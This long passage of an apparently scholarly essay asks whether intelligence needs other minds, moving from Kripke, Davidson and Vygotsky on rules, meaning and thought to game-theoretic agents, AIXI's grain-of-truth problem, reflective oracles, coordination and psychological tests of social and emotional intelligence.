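The best-known argument for the social reading comes from Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke set the argument out without endorsing it. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

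x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, she should have said 5 to match what she meant before. The suggestion is crazy, as Kripke admits, but all her past answers fit it. She might reply that she learned a general instruction, such as to count the two heaps together. The sceptic will say she could have meant something odd by "count" as well.

She might also say that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke has three objections to this. First, she has no disposition to answer when the numbers are too long for her to take in, so her dispositions can't distinguish addition from a function that differs from it only for those numbers. Second, a person who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and we want to call this a mistake in addition, not a correct answer to some other problem. Third, a disposition determines only what she will say, not what she should say given what she means.

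Kripke's solution is to stop looking for a fact about her that makes it true that she means addition. On his account, we are entitled to say that she means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially in easy cases. This makes the community indispensable, because a person considered alone has nobody to agree with and, like the diary writer, has only her own sense of being right.

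Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, objects that the sceptic doubts what an individual means but doesn't apply the same doubt to a community. A community has also added only finitely many numbers, and all its answers fit countless functions like quus. If its members can set the doubt aside by treating one another as meaning addition, a solitary person can do the same with her earlier self. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive moments of one person's life. Two villagers who count a heap of fruit and get different totals will conclude that somebody has made a mistake. Hayy could conclude the same if his evening and morning counts of the heap differed.

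Blackburn points out that a judgement can be correct without other people's agreement. If everybody else began saying that 57 + 68 is 5, the one person who said 125 would still be right. Blackburn contrasts this with an orchestra that has no score, where playing a wrong note just means clashing with the other players. So it is hard to see why having nobody to agree with him should prevent Hayy from being right.

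Wright (1984) doubts that Kripke's solution is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rules credits one reason for such doubts to Paul Boghossian. Kripke replaces facts about meaning with conditions under which we may say "she means addition". But those conditions are a rule for using a sentence, so the sceptic can ask what makes that our rule rather than some quus-like alternative.

A community might still follow its rules more reliably than an individual does. In *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book, Pears asks whether Crusoe's use of words might change during his solitary years without his noticing. If it did, his morning and evening counts might both be wrong in the same way, and a neighbour could help him catch the error. But a community can also change its usage without noticing, as English speakers have since Chaucer. A second person makes errors easier to catch,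 which supports the practical claim about company but doesn't show that a lone speaker can't make errors.

A person can also discover mistakes by checking against the world. Blackburn borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a Crusoe who has been alone since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it on demand, perhaps with the help of diagrams. Whether he has succeeded depends on the colours of the cube, however confident he feels. Kripke suggests that we may say this Crusoe follows rules, but that in doing so we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him. On Kripke's view, only an individual "considered in isolation" cannot follow a rule. Blackburn replies that we apply our own criteria to everything we describe. We use them when we say that there is a tree on an uninhabited island, but the tree would be there whatever we thought.

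He goes further and defends the diarist. In Wittgenstein's story, nothing depends on her entries. If she used them to predict when the sensation would return, some predictions would fail, and she could no longer believe that whatever seemed right to her was right. This extension is more controversial than the defence of Crusoe, because Wittgenstein was asking how "S" came to have a meaning that she could use in a prediction. The case of Hayy doesn't depend on the extension, because anyone can see fruit and tides.

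None of this refutes the sceptic about plus and quus. Blackburn suggests that dispositions may reach further than Kripke thinks. A glass is fragile even on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there, and perhaps a person can be disposed to give answers that she won't live long enough to reach. Boghossian responds that the glass would break there just as it is, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. But no village has a brain that size either, so someone who concludes that Hayy means nothing by his marks should conclude that nobody means anything by theirs.

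### Two creatures and a berry

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a different reason for thinking that a mind needs other minds. In *Rational Animals*, he counts a creature as rational if it has attitudes such as beliefs and desires, but he does not say whether dolphins or apes qualify. He borrows an example from Malcolm in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves unseen into a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. We naturally say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks the cat is in the oldest tree in sight, if the oak happens to be that tree, and doubts that there is a good way to answer. He argues that believing something about a tree requires many other beliefs about trees, and he sees no evidence that a creature without language has them.

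Davidson then argues that having beliefs requires having the concept of a belief. Suppose you think there is a coin in your pocket and find that there isn't. You are surprised, but you wouldn't be if you had no belief about what was in your pocket. Davidson thinks this kind of surprise requires being aware that what you believed was false. That awareness requires the idea of a world that is the way it is regardless of what anyone thinks, and he holds that creatures get this idea by communicating with each other about things they can both observe.

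The same arrangement is supposed to settle what thoughts are about. When Hayy sees a berry, the causes of his thought include the berry, the light coming from it and the image on his retina. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes triangulation, Davidson's account of which cause the thought is about. If another creature reacts both to the berry and to Hayy's reactions, lines drawn from each creature to what it is reacting to will meet at the berry, not at Hayy's retina, because the other creature isn't reacting to his retina. When the two react differently to the same berry, one of them may be wrong. Davidson developed this argument in later essays, including *The Second Person*.

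One difficulty is that the lines from two people to the causes of their reactions meet in too many places. Two people who jump at a clap of thunder are both reacting to the sound, but also to the lightning that caused it and the weather that caused the lightning. A second person rules out the causes inside the first one's head, but something else has to choose among the rest. It might be what the creatures can do with each candidate. But that would also work for Hayy on his own, since he can pick and eat a berry but not the light it reflects. He can also look at the berry from one side, walk round it and feel it with his eyes shut, and the lines from these experiences meet at the berry without a second person.

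Another question is how a second creature would help if neither could think alone. *Triangulating on Thought and Norms* raises it in discussing a recent defence of Davidson by Robert Myers and Claudine Verheggen. Two frogs may snap at the same fly and dodge each other, but nobody infers from this that they have beliefs about flies. Verheggen excludes the frogs by requiring the interaction to be linguistic. But creatures that talk to each other already have thoughts, so their talking can't explain how thought began. Verheggen accepts this because she aims to identify something thought requires, not to explain thought in simpler terms. She holds that thought requires linguistic interaction because nothing else can make a creature aware that it might be mistaken.

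Davidson conceded in *Rational Animals* that he didn't know how to prove this last step. He said only that he had no idea how else anyone could arrive at the concept of objective truth.

Animals and infants are the obvious counterexamples. A dog that barks up the wrong tree is mistaken about where the cat is, whether or not it knows what a mistake is. Critics can therefore accept that a believer must be able to be wrong but deny that it must have the idea of being wrong. An infant who has no words yet seems to want a cup and to expect it to be where she last saw it. It is also hard to see how she could learn the word "cup" if she had no thoughts about what her mother was holding. Davidson replies that such descriptions of speechless creatures are useful but may not be literally true, as when we say that a heat-seeking missile wants to hit an aeroplane. On this view, the dog's state has many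 of the same effects as a belief, including sending it to the wrong tree, but is not a belief.

If Davidson is right that a thinker needs the idea of error, a failed prediction looks like a good way to acquire it. Hayy ties on his leaves, they wither, and he has to try something else. Davidson could say that Hayy has merely replaced one expectation with another, without judging that the earlier one was false. That may be true of some animals. But if Hayy remembers what he expected, compares it with what happened and is warier of similar expectations afterwards, he is treating his thoughts as true or false depending on how the world is. His past expectation can conflict with his present observation, much as two speakers' beliefs can conflict. A second speaker seems to add only more frequent disagreements and perhaps a name for them.

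### Thinking that begins between people

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934, approached the question through child development. In *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions* (Vygotsky, 1978), he gives the example of pointing. A baby reaches for something too far away, and his fingers make grasping movements in the air. At first, this is only a failed attempt to grab the object. Then his mother sees what he wants and comes to help, so the movement affects a person instead of the object. The child only later understands it as pointing and uses it to direct her. The movement becomes simpler, since he no longer needs to look as if he is grasping.

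Vygotsky generalises from this to every function in a child's cultural development, which he says "appears twice", first between people and then within the child. He applies this to voluntary attention, logical memory and the formation of concepts. He calls the change internalisation, and says that it takes a long series of steps and alters the function. In his view, a child who first needs external signs to help her remember later uses signs in her head instead, though to an observer she may seem to have returned to the unaided memory of a very young child.

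This is a claim about where certain abilities come from, and it is narrower than it may sound. By higher functions, Vygotsky means those that involve signs and tools, such as tying a knot to remember an errand. He accepts that children have a "natural" kind of memory before that. Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, also says that thought and word have separate roots and become connected only in the course of development. Someone who holds that there is no thought at all without language therefore can't claim him as an ally. (His exact words also need some care, because *Lev Vygotsky*, a study of his reception, warns that posthumous editing and mistakes in translation have distorted his work.)

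Vygotsky says that all the higher functions originate in relations between people. Even if that is true of every child, it doesn't follow that they must originate that way. Nearly everyone who can tie a bowline learned it from somebody, but a person with a rope and enough time could discover it. To show that the higher functions can't develop without other people, we would need to know what happens to children who have no company, and his example of the baby and his mother doesn't show this. A solitary person might also invent a sign for her own use. If the woman on the island cut a notch in a post each time the tide came in, she would have an external aid to memory. But she grew up among people who kept count of things, and Vygotsky would say that this is why it occurred to her.

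Hayy's case is harder for either side to use as evidence. He had no mother to interpret his reaching, but the roe came when he cried. Once he could imitate the deer's calls for help, he was using sounds to influence others, as the baby learns to do by pointing. If Vygotsky is right, this may have been a start toward thinking, though the roe could not have taught him to count.

### Past, possible and present company

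Taken strictly, Wittgenstein's argument about the diary requires only that a language be one somebody else could learn, even if nobody ever does. Hayy's marks on the fruit trees meet this condition. The records of a machine that had always been alone would also meet it, if someone who found them could work out what they meant.

It is less clear whether Kripke's argument requires actual company. On the weaker reading, Crusoe again needs only possible company, because it is enough that we could take him into our community and judge him by our criteria. The stronger reading requires an actual community. *Normativity and Community* defends a thesis of this kind, that rules and standards of correctness can exist only within communities and that socially isolated individuals can't create them. Whether that excludes the shipwrecked woman depends on what counts as isolation. *Private Language Problem*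 states a version that denies language only to a person who has always lived in isolation. She could keep the language she learned before the shipwreck, so this version requires past company.

Davidson's argument also requires a thinker to have interacted with at least one other creature in the past. He accepted a consequence of this in 1987, when he imagined that lightning struck a swamp and happened to produce an exact physical replica of him. He denied that the replica would have any thoughts, because it had never learned what its words meant. He would have had to say the same of a robot that a freak accident assembled on the beach, however well it built shelters. I suspect most people would take this as a reason to doubt the argument, although Davidson didn't.

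Vygotsky's thesis also makes past social interaction necessary, but only for human children and only for the higher mental functions. It gives no reason to deny that a machine could have those functions from the start, or that a very different animal could develop them alone.

None of the four requires other people to be present. The woman can go on thinking alone on her island, and at worst her use of words may slowly drift, as Pears describes.

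The arguments are also about thought and meaning, whereas general intelligence is about achieving goals. Davidson denies that a dog has beliefs, but not that it can find its way home. Suppose a creature that had always been alone could predict the tides, build good shelters and write proofs in which no mathematician could find a mistake. On the strongest readings of Kripke and Davidson, it would have no beliefs about the tides and its proofs would mean nothing to it, but it would still achieve goals such as staying dry.

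## Are other agents just another part of the environment?

A creature alone on an island has only weather, terrain and food to deal with. If a second creature arrives and wants the same cave, the first may need abilities it didn't need before. Silver and colleagues think a theory of general intelligence needs no additions to cover this. In their view, an agent observes other agents and affects them "just as it observes and affects any other aspect of its environment".

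Silver and colleagues reject a common approach from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. That approach equates social intelligence with finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own. For example, if everyone in a town drives on the left, no driver gains by moving to the right alone. An agent designed this way needs a special objective for dealing with others, whereas the agent Silver and colleagues describe needs only reward.

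Their view has practical advantages. Equilibrium strategies suit opponents who play well, but real opponents can be careless or furious, and pacifying an angry aggressor is hard to describe as an equilibrium. An agent that maximises reward can learn how a particular opponent behaves and exploit that behaviour, so it may do better than by playing an equilibrium (Silver and colleagues cite Shoham, Powers and Grenager for this point). A game can also have several equilibria with different payoffs, while the highest reward an agent can expect in a given environment is a single number.

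Silver and colleagues allow for agents that adapt. Another agent's behaviour may depend on how it was treated before, but so may that of a jammed door that opens only after several attempts. If other agents are learning to maximise their own reward, an agent may have to bluff, hide information or act partly at random. Silver and colleagues expect it to learn all this by pursuing reward.

### A hundred rounds of matching pennies

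In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment. One player, the matcher, wins a point from the other if the coins show the same side and loses a point to the other if they differ. Suppose they play 100 rounds.

The matcher might follow a deterministic rule, however intricate, that can depend on everything that has happened so far. If her opponent knows the rule and can simulate it, he will predict each of her moves, play the opposite and win every round, leaving her at −100. A cleverer rule helps only if it is too complicated for him to simulate. If she tosses a fair coin each round instead, he can't predict her moves, and her average result is 0 whatever he does.

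Now suppose he plays carelessly and shows heads 70% of the time, regardless of what she does. Flipping her coin still earns her 0 on average. If she always shows heads, she can expect to win 70 and lose 30 over 100 rounds, for a gain of 40. This is the advantage that Silver and colleagues have in mind, but she has to become predictable to get it. If he notices after 50 rounds, when she is about 20 points ahead, and switches to tails, she will lose her lead in about 20 rounds unless she notices too. He may even have shown too many heads on purpose to draw her in.

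A door that opens on the tenth push also responds to what a learner has done, and she may need a while to discover the pattern. But the door won't start requiring eleven pushes because she has learned that ten work. An opponent who wants her points has a reason to change his rule as soon as she works it out, so what she learns about him can stop being true because she learned it.

None of this refutes Silver and colleagues. The matcher always wants points, and, as they say, what she should do depends on what her opponent will do. A learner that cared only about reward could learn to choose by flipping a coin. But the opponent, who is part of her environment, is also trying to predict her, and this causes trouble for theories of ideal learners.

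### Predicting an equal

AIXI is a Bayesian agent, meaning that it has a list of hypotheses and revises their probabilities as evidence comes in. Each revision multiplies a hypothesis's probability by some factor, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. The agent can therefore come to believe the truth only if the truth was on its list from the start. Game theorists say that a prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives the other players' actual strategies a nonzero probability.

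This is not very demanding for a solitary agent. AIXI's list contains every environment that a computer could simulate, including the careless player who shows heads 70% of the time and, presumably, the tides. But no computer can run AIXI itself, so no environment on the list contains a second AIXI. If two AIXIs met, each would lack the true hypothesis about the other. A false hypothesis might still predict fairly well for a while, but there would be no guarantee.

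Adding the missing agents to the list is a difficult way to solve the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma to show why. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that every policy on an agent's list has the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", where t may be infinite. The agent's best plan is to cooperate until it is confident enough that the other is about to defect, and then defect forever. This plan has the same form, so it is on the list too. Two such agents can therefore learn to predict each other, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

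If we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best plan may no longer be on the list. The agent might do best, for instance, to defect once and then make peace. Adding that plan would give the agent a new possibility to respond to, and its best response might be missing again. Leike and colleagues describe this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is reasoning about. Two agents can't both be more powerful than each other. An agent also can't list every conceivable strategy, because there are too many to assign useful probabilities to.

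The problem also arises if the players try to simulate each other. To predict the second player, the first has to simulate him simulating her, and so on, so neither simulation ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* that is in effect a game of matching pennies. Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley would expect him to think.

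### An oracle that can toss a coin

Leike and colleagues' solution relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Fallenstein and others had defined a year earlier. Given a program and a probability, such as 1/2, the oracle returns whether the program's chance of outputting 1 is higher. The program may also consult the oracle, which seems to create a paradox. A program could use the oracle to predict whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then output the opposite, so any definite answer would be false.

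The oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly the number in the question. It answers the contrary program's question by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 half the time and 0 half the time, so neither answer is wrong. The matcher protected herself in much the same way from an opponent who could simulate her.

Suppose the agent's list contains every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce. This list is at least as wide as AIXI's, since it includes everything an ordinary program could produce. To choose between two actions, the agent asks the oracle which is worth more, and if they are worth the same, the oracle may pick one at random. A program with the oracle can therefore compute the agent's best policy, so the list includes an environment containing another agent like it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement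 Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, states that such an agent has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents "of equal power".

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. But Leike and colleagues proved that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that get arbitrarily close to the right answer. Nobody running the program could tell how close its latest guess was, so they wouldn't know when to stop. Agents that need this much computation are far from anything an engineer could build, but the proof shows that equals can predict each other without contradiction.

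The original grain-of-truth problem was about Bayesian players who know which game they are playing and learn only how the others play. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games, and Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its authors, later wrote that it did not fully formulate or prove a solution to the original problem. They supply one, proving that such players, in a game repeated forever, come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. They also construct limit-computable oracles for agents with more than two options, and an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

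Even with a grain of truth, agents may learn badly if they don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its pattern, but neither tries because each began with a strong belief that any change would lead to zero reward forever.

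Neither this failure nor its remedy is particularly social. A castaway convinced that every unfamiliar berry was deadly would never find out which ones were safe. The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough to discover that a fear is unfounded. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, they eventually have almost nothing to gain by changing strategy in any computable environment.

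### Including oneself in the world

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues argue that the boundary between agent and environment is part of the difficulty. Their co-authors include Hutter, who defined AIXI, and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Science* article on intelligence as inherently social.

Many reinforcement learning programs learn to do more of whatever worked in the past. This is sensible if the world keeps following the same rules, but an action that worked against an opponent may stop working once the opponent learns. Some programs try to estimate how their actions will change what other agents learn. According to Meulemans and colleagues, however, these programs often assume that the other agents are not making similar estimates.

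They propose that an agent should predict its own actions along with everything else. Each of its hypotheses then describes a whole universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. This lets the agent use its own expected actions as evidence about others, and their observed actions as evidence about itself. For example, if two robots run the same program, each can reason that the other will probably act as it does in a similar situation.

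What seems rational for an agent can change when it faces a copy of itself. Suppose two identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Standard game theory recommends defection because it scores higher whatever the other program does. But identical programs in identical situations will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. A program that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's will cooperate and get 3.

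Many philosophers reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause its twin's. They favour causal decision theory, which says to choose an action for its effects. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which says the best action is the one the agent would most like to learn it had taken. The formal results don't settle this debate, because they assume that agents reason evidentially. They show that if such agents have a grain of truth, they converge on behaviour in which each does approximately the best it can by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.

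Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to describe an ideal agent whose list of universes includes every computable one. Two such agents can predict each other consistently at any depth of "she thinks that he thinks". The researchers also prove that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to expect others to resemble it, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. This weakens the earlier objection that universal intelligence gives almost no weight to worlds with other agents, because even if the first agent takes many bits to describe, a second that shares most of its program adds far fewer.

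On this theory, the agent itself is part of the world, as other agents are. A castaway, for example, is part of her island, since she can fall ill or break a leg. Predicting her own choice could help her predict another person's, because that person might well reason as she does. It wouldn't help her predict where a storm will go, because a storm doesn't make decisions by the same method.

### Several good answers

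Prediction is not enough when agents have to choose the same solution from several that would work equally well. Someone who arrives in a town where everyone drives on the left can watch the traffic. If two people who have never driven before meet on an empty road, either side would work as long as they both chose it. Each wants to do whatever the other will expect, but neither has anything to observe.

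Chater (2023) writes in *How could we make a social robot?* that almost all non-trivial interactions have many possible equilibria, so people need some way to settle on the same one. He proposes that they use "virtual bargaining", in which each person imagines what they would agree on if they could discuss it, and then does their part. This avoids a regress in which each tries to predict the other's predictions, because both start from what "we" should do.

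He illustrates this with an experiment by Misyak and others. Each of three boxes contained either a banana, which earned both players points, or a scorpion, which lost them points. One player, the sender, could see what was in each box but could communicate only by placing a single token on a box. The other, the receiver, then decided which boxes to open. The players could not agree on a code beforehand, and the researchers paired them anonymously with new partners after every trial.

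When both players knew that there was one banana, the obvious code was to put the token on the banana's box. But this was one of six possible codes that match each position of the banana with a different position of the token. In another, the token would go one box to the right of the banana, or on the first box if the banana was in the last. If each player picked one of the six at random, the receiver would find the banana a third of the time, which is no better than ignoring the token.

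When both players knew there were two bananas and one scorpion, senders typically marked the scorpion and receivers opened the other two boxes, so the same token now meant "avoid" instead of "open". Senders marked the scorpion much less often when they knew the receiver hadn't been told how many bananas there were. They also typically went back to marking a banana when both players knew the receiver could open only one box. Chater explains these changes by common knowledge, which is what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on.

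In principle, a reward-maximising agent could learn any of these codes by playing many rounds with the same partner. With a new partner on every trial, it would need expectations that the partner already shared, and it could not get these from the boxes. It might learn them by watching other people play, or it might already have them if it was similar enough to its partner. A solitary agent would have had no one to watch. It could reason that the simplest code is the most likely, but this would help only if it and its partner found the same codes simple.

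Chater also distinguishes interacting with someone from merely acting on them. If a delegate at a conference can't find the registration desk, a colleague could point out the way, and the two would share a small plan. He could also pick her up and carry her there, which would get her to the same place but treat her like any other object. Silver and colleagues can still describe the pointing as an agent affecting its environment to gain a reward, but their description leaves out that pointing works only because she recognises that he means to help her.

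### Measuring skill with others

If social intelligence is a distinct ability, we should be able to say what a test of it would measure. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, propose two definitions. Competitive social intelligence is the ability to get the best performance when other agents are competing for the same rewards. Cooperative social intelligence is the same ability when the other agents share the rewards. A generous, outgoing person who performs badly among others is sociable but, by these definitions, not socially intelligent.

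Their formal measure, slightly simplified, resembles the formula for universal intelligence, with extra sums for the agent's role and its companions:

Υ(π) = Σ w(μ) Σ w(i) Σ w(l) R(π, μ, i, l)

R is agent π's expected average reward in environment μ when π plays role i alongside a group of other agents, l. The three weights, w, determine how much each environment, role and group counts. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo conclude that social intelligence is relative, because nobody can calculate the score without specifying the other agents.

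In matching pennies, how well a strategy does depends on the opponents. Suppose two players face the same opponents, and each wins 1 point when the coins match and loses 1 when they don't. One always plays heads and the other tosses a fair coin. Against careless opponents who show heads 70% of the time, the first averages +0.4 a round and the second averages 0. Against opponents who can simulate any fixed rule, the first averages −1 and the second still averages 0. If half the opponents are of each kind, the first averages −0.3. Always playing heads is the better strategy only if fewer than about 29% of opponents can simulate it, so neither player is more socially intelligent against every mix of opponents.

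A test isn't social just because it includes other agents. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo imagine two agents in separate but identical mazes, each unaware of the other. A tester could make their rewards depend on each other by giving each agent the average of their two scores, or by subtracting one agent's score from the other's, but the agents still wouldn't be interacting. The researchers argue that a proper test has to check how much an agent's actions and rewards change when the other agents are replaced with different ones.

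The player with the fair coin would score zero on both checks, since she behaves the same way and averages the same result against everyone. Hers is the equilibrium strategy, and it works whatever her opponent does, but exploiting a careless player requires learning something about him. This supports Silver and colleagues' view that finding an equilibrium is a poor definition of social intelligence.

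However, passing these checks doesn't show that the other agents have minds. Machines that rolled boulders along different paths would pass, because replacing one machine with another would change both what a sensible agent did and how well it did. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo want to exclude problems that general intelligence alone can solve, which the checks can't do by themselves. They also say the difference between social and general intelligence depends on which environments and agents one chooses.

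The 2012 experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, described earlier, shows how difficult the separation is in practice. Simple learning programs competed for rewards in a world of nine cells, and they did badly once other agents joined them. The researchers ran each scenario in 100 randomly generated environments and also tested cooperation by giving every agent the average of the group's rewards.

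When the three learners shared rewards with an agent that moved at random, they did worse on average than when the same four agents competed. The researchers explain that a learner's reward didn't clearly show whether its own move had been good, because the reward also depended on the other agents' moves. Without the random agent, and with many more training steps, sharing worked slightly better than competition, though the benefit was uneven. When two pairs of learners competed as teams, one member of a team usually averaged about 0.13 while its partner stayed close to 0.

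Part of the difficulty is working out which of one's own actions led to a shared reward. Teammates face this problem, but so does a farmer whose harvest depends on both her work and the rain. The learners also did well alongside other agents when the environment was very simple, which suggests that the other agents added to the overall difficulty.

### A domain or a limit on the theory?

Playing against the careless opponent hardly counts as a separate domain, because noticing that heads comes up 70% of the time takes the same skill as noticing that a coin is biased. Being unpredictable on purpose is a better candidate. A solitary agent might act at random to explore, but it would have no reason to hide its next move, since no other agent would be trying to predict it.

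Mutual prediction also has its own structure, but its solutions are quite general. Leike and colleagues' agents update beliefs and maximise reward as AIXI does, but with a wider list of hypotheses and an oracle to consult. They have no separate faculty for understanding minds. I think this makes the grain-of-truth problem a limit on the earlier theory rather than evidence of a special domain. AIXI's list works only if the agent is more powerful than anything in its environment, which isn't true when the environment contains an equal. Meulemans and colleagues change the theory further by putting the agent inside the world it predicts, but they also keep the general method of learning.

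Coordination looks the most like a domain, because it depends on specific knowledge of what one's partners will find obvious. Someone who knows which side of the road people drive on has an advantage that skill at predicting tides would not give her. Chater would probably disagree, since he argues that simulating a bargain can draw on anything two people know, and that a machine able to do it would need to capture almost all of human intelligence. Both claims could be true, since local conventions may be specialised knowledge even if working out a new one takes almost all of a person's intelligence.

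These problems arise when another agent appears, and they don't show that a solitary agent would be bad at anything else, such as forming hypotheses about tides and berries. They do make AIXI's perfect score less impressive, because the score covers only environments that a computer could simulate, and none of those contains another AIXI.

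## Is social skill separate from general intelligence?

The psychologist Edward Thorndike observed in a 1920 magazine article, *Intelligence and Its Uses*, that the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman for lack of social intelligence. Thorndike thought people have an abstract intelligence for ideas, a mechanical one for objects and a social one for other people. If he was right, social interaction is a domain with its own skills, and a person or a machine could be good at it and bad at most other things, or the reverse.

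A domain can be separate and still draw on general ability. Knowing chess openings helps only with chess, but people who learn quickly probably learn chess quickly too. So Thorndike could be right even if socially skilled people also tend to reason well, but he would be wrong if general ability fully accounted for how well people deal with others.

### Testing for a social intelligence

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even ones as different as Classics and mathematics. He proposed that performance on every test depends on a general factor, g, and on abilities specific to that test. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) recounts that Louis Thurstone instead proposed seven primary abilities, and that later psychologists reconciled the two views by arranging abilities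 in a hierarchy. The best-known hierarchy, Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, groups many narrow abilities into a few broad ones, such as solving unfamiliar problems, and puts g above them to explain why the broad abilities are correlated.

However, g describes differences between people. If everyone recognised faces equally well, scores on a face test wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything, even if a region of the brain did nothing but recognise faces. Studies of g can therefore show whether people who are good with others also reason well, but they show much less about whether the two abilities use the same mechanisms.

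The George Washington Social Intelligence Test, from the late 1920s, was an early attempt to measure what Edward Thorndike meant by social intelligence. People taking it had to judge awkward situations, remember names and faces, identify the mental state behind a remark and choose the best ending for a joke. Their scores correlated at .54 with scores on a test of mental alertness (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a 1937 review, Robert Thorndike, Edward's son, and Saul Stein concluded that the test relied so heavily on words and ideas that it mostly measured abstract intelligence.

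Edward Thorndike had expected this difficulty. He thought a proper test would need faces, voices and gestures, as well as real people to respond to and time to adapt to them, none of which a written test has. In 1978, Daniel Keating gave students several written measures of social intelligence and several of academic intelligence. The social measures correlated no better with one another than with the academic ones. There may have been no single social skill to find, or the measures may have been poor, since one of them was a test of moral reasoning.

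Later researchers had more success with emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions. In *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) used the scores of 688 students to compare several statistical models of how the abilities might fit together. In the best model, emotional intelligence was a broad ability under g, alongside abilities such as visual processing and solving unfamiliar problems. They proposed adding it to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

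Their commercial test of emotional intelligence scored answers by consensus, so people may score well partly by answering as others do. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) therefore repeated the analysis with 830 people and different tests. Participants identified emotions from ten photographs of eyes and answered multiple-choice questions about what people would feel and how to handle emotional situations. They also continued series of letters and numbers and solved verbal reasoning problems.

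Scores on the three emotional tests had an average correlation of .50 with one another and .38 with the two reasoning tests. A model with a single ability behind all five tests fitted poorly, scoring .81 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and .90 is acceptable. A model with emotional intelligence as a separate ability under general intelligence (g) scored .94. In that model, emotional intelligence had a correlation of .70 with g, so g accounted for 49% of its variation. Solving letter and number series, a non-social skill, had a similar correlation with g (.74).

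This is reasonable evidence for a group of emotional abilities that general intelligence doesn't fully explain. But the study used only two reasoning tests, and the model gave sensible results only after Evans and colleagues forced verbal reasoning to coincide with g. The figure of .70 may therefore partly reflect the old problem that written questions about feelings also test verbal skill. The participants also didn't interact with anyone, and someone could know how to calm an angry customer but be bad at doing it.

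### Catching cheats

If a class of social problems has its own mental machinery, people should solve those problems better than other problems with the same logical form. The evolutionary psychologist Leda Cosmides tested this in *The Logic of Social Exchange* (1989), using a puzzle invented by Peter Wason. Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and someone claims that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check this, you need to turn over A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, many by choosing A and 4.

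Cosmides told students about an imaginary culture in which a man may eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, only if he has the tattoo that married men wear. Each card stood for a man, with what he was eating on one side and whether he had a tattoo on the other. About 75% of 24 students correctly chose to check the cards for the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Only about 21% succeeded when the story presented the same rule as a description of what people in different places ate.

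She then reversed the rule to "If a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root." Logically, only a tattooed man who isn't eating cassava could break this rule. Most students still picked the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo, either of whom might be taking the benefit without having earned it. Cosmides concluded that evolution had equipped people with procedures for reasoning about social exchange, including one for detecting cheats.

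Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto gave a different explanation in *Relevance Theory Explains the Selection Task* (1995). They argued that people choose the cards that seem most relevant to the rule as they understand it, and that a card seems more relevant if they would learn more from it for less effort. A story about cheating makes it easy to think of a man who eats cassava without a tattoo, so the right cards stand out. If this is correct, a story without social exchange should help just as much, as long as it brings the right exception to mind. In one version they tested, a machine that was supposed to print an E on the back of every card with a 6 had been printing other letters, and a repairman claimed to have fixed it. More than half of the participants chose the right cards.

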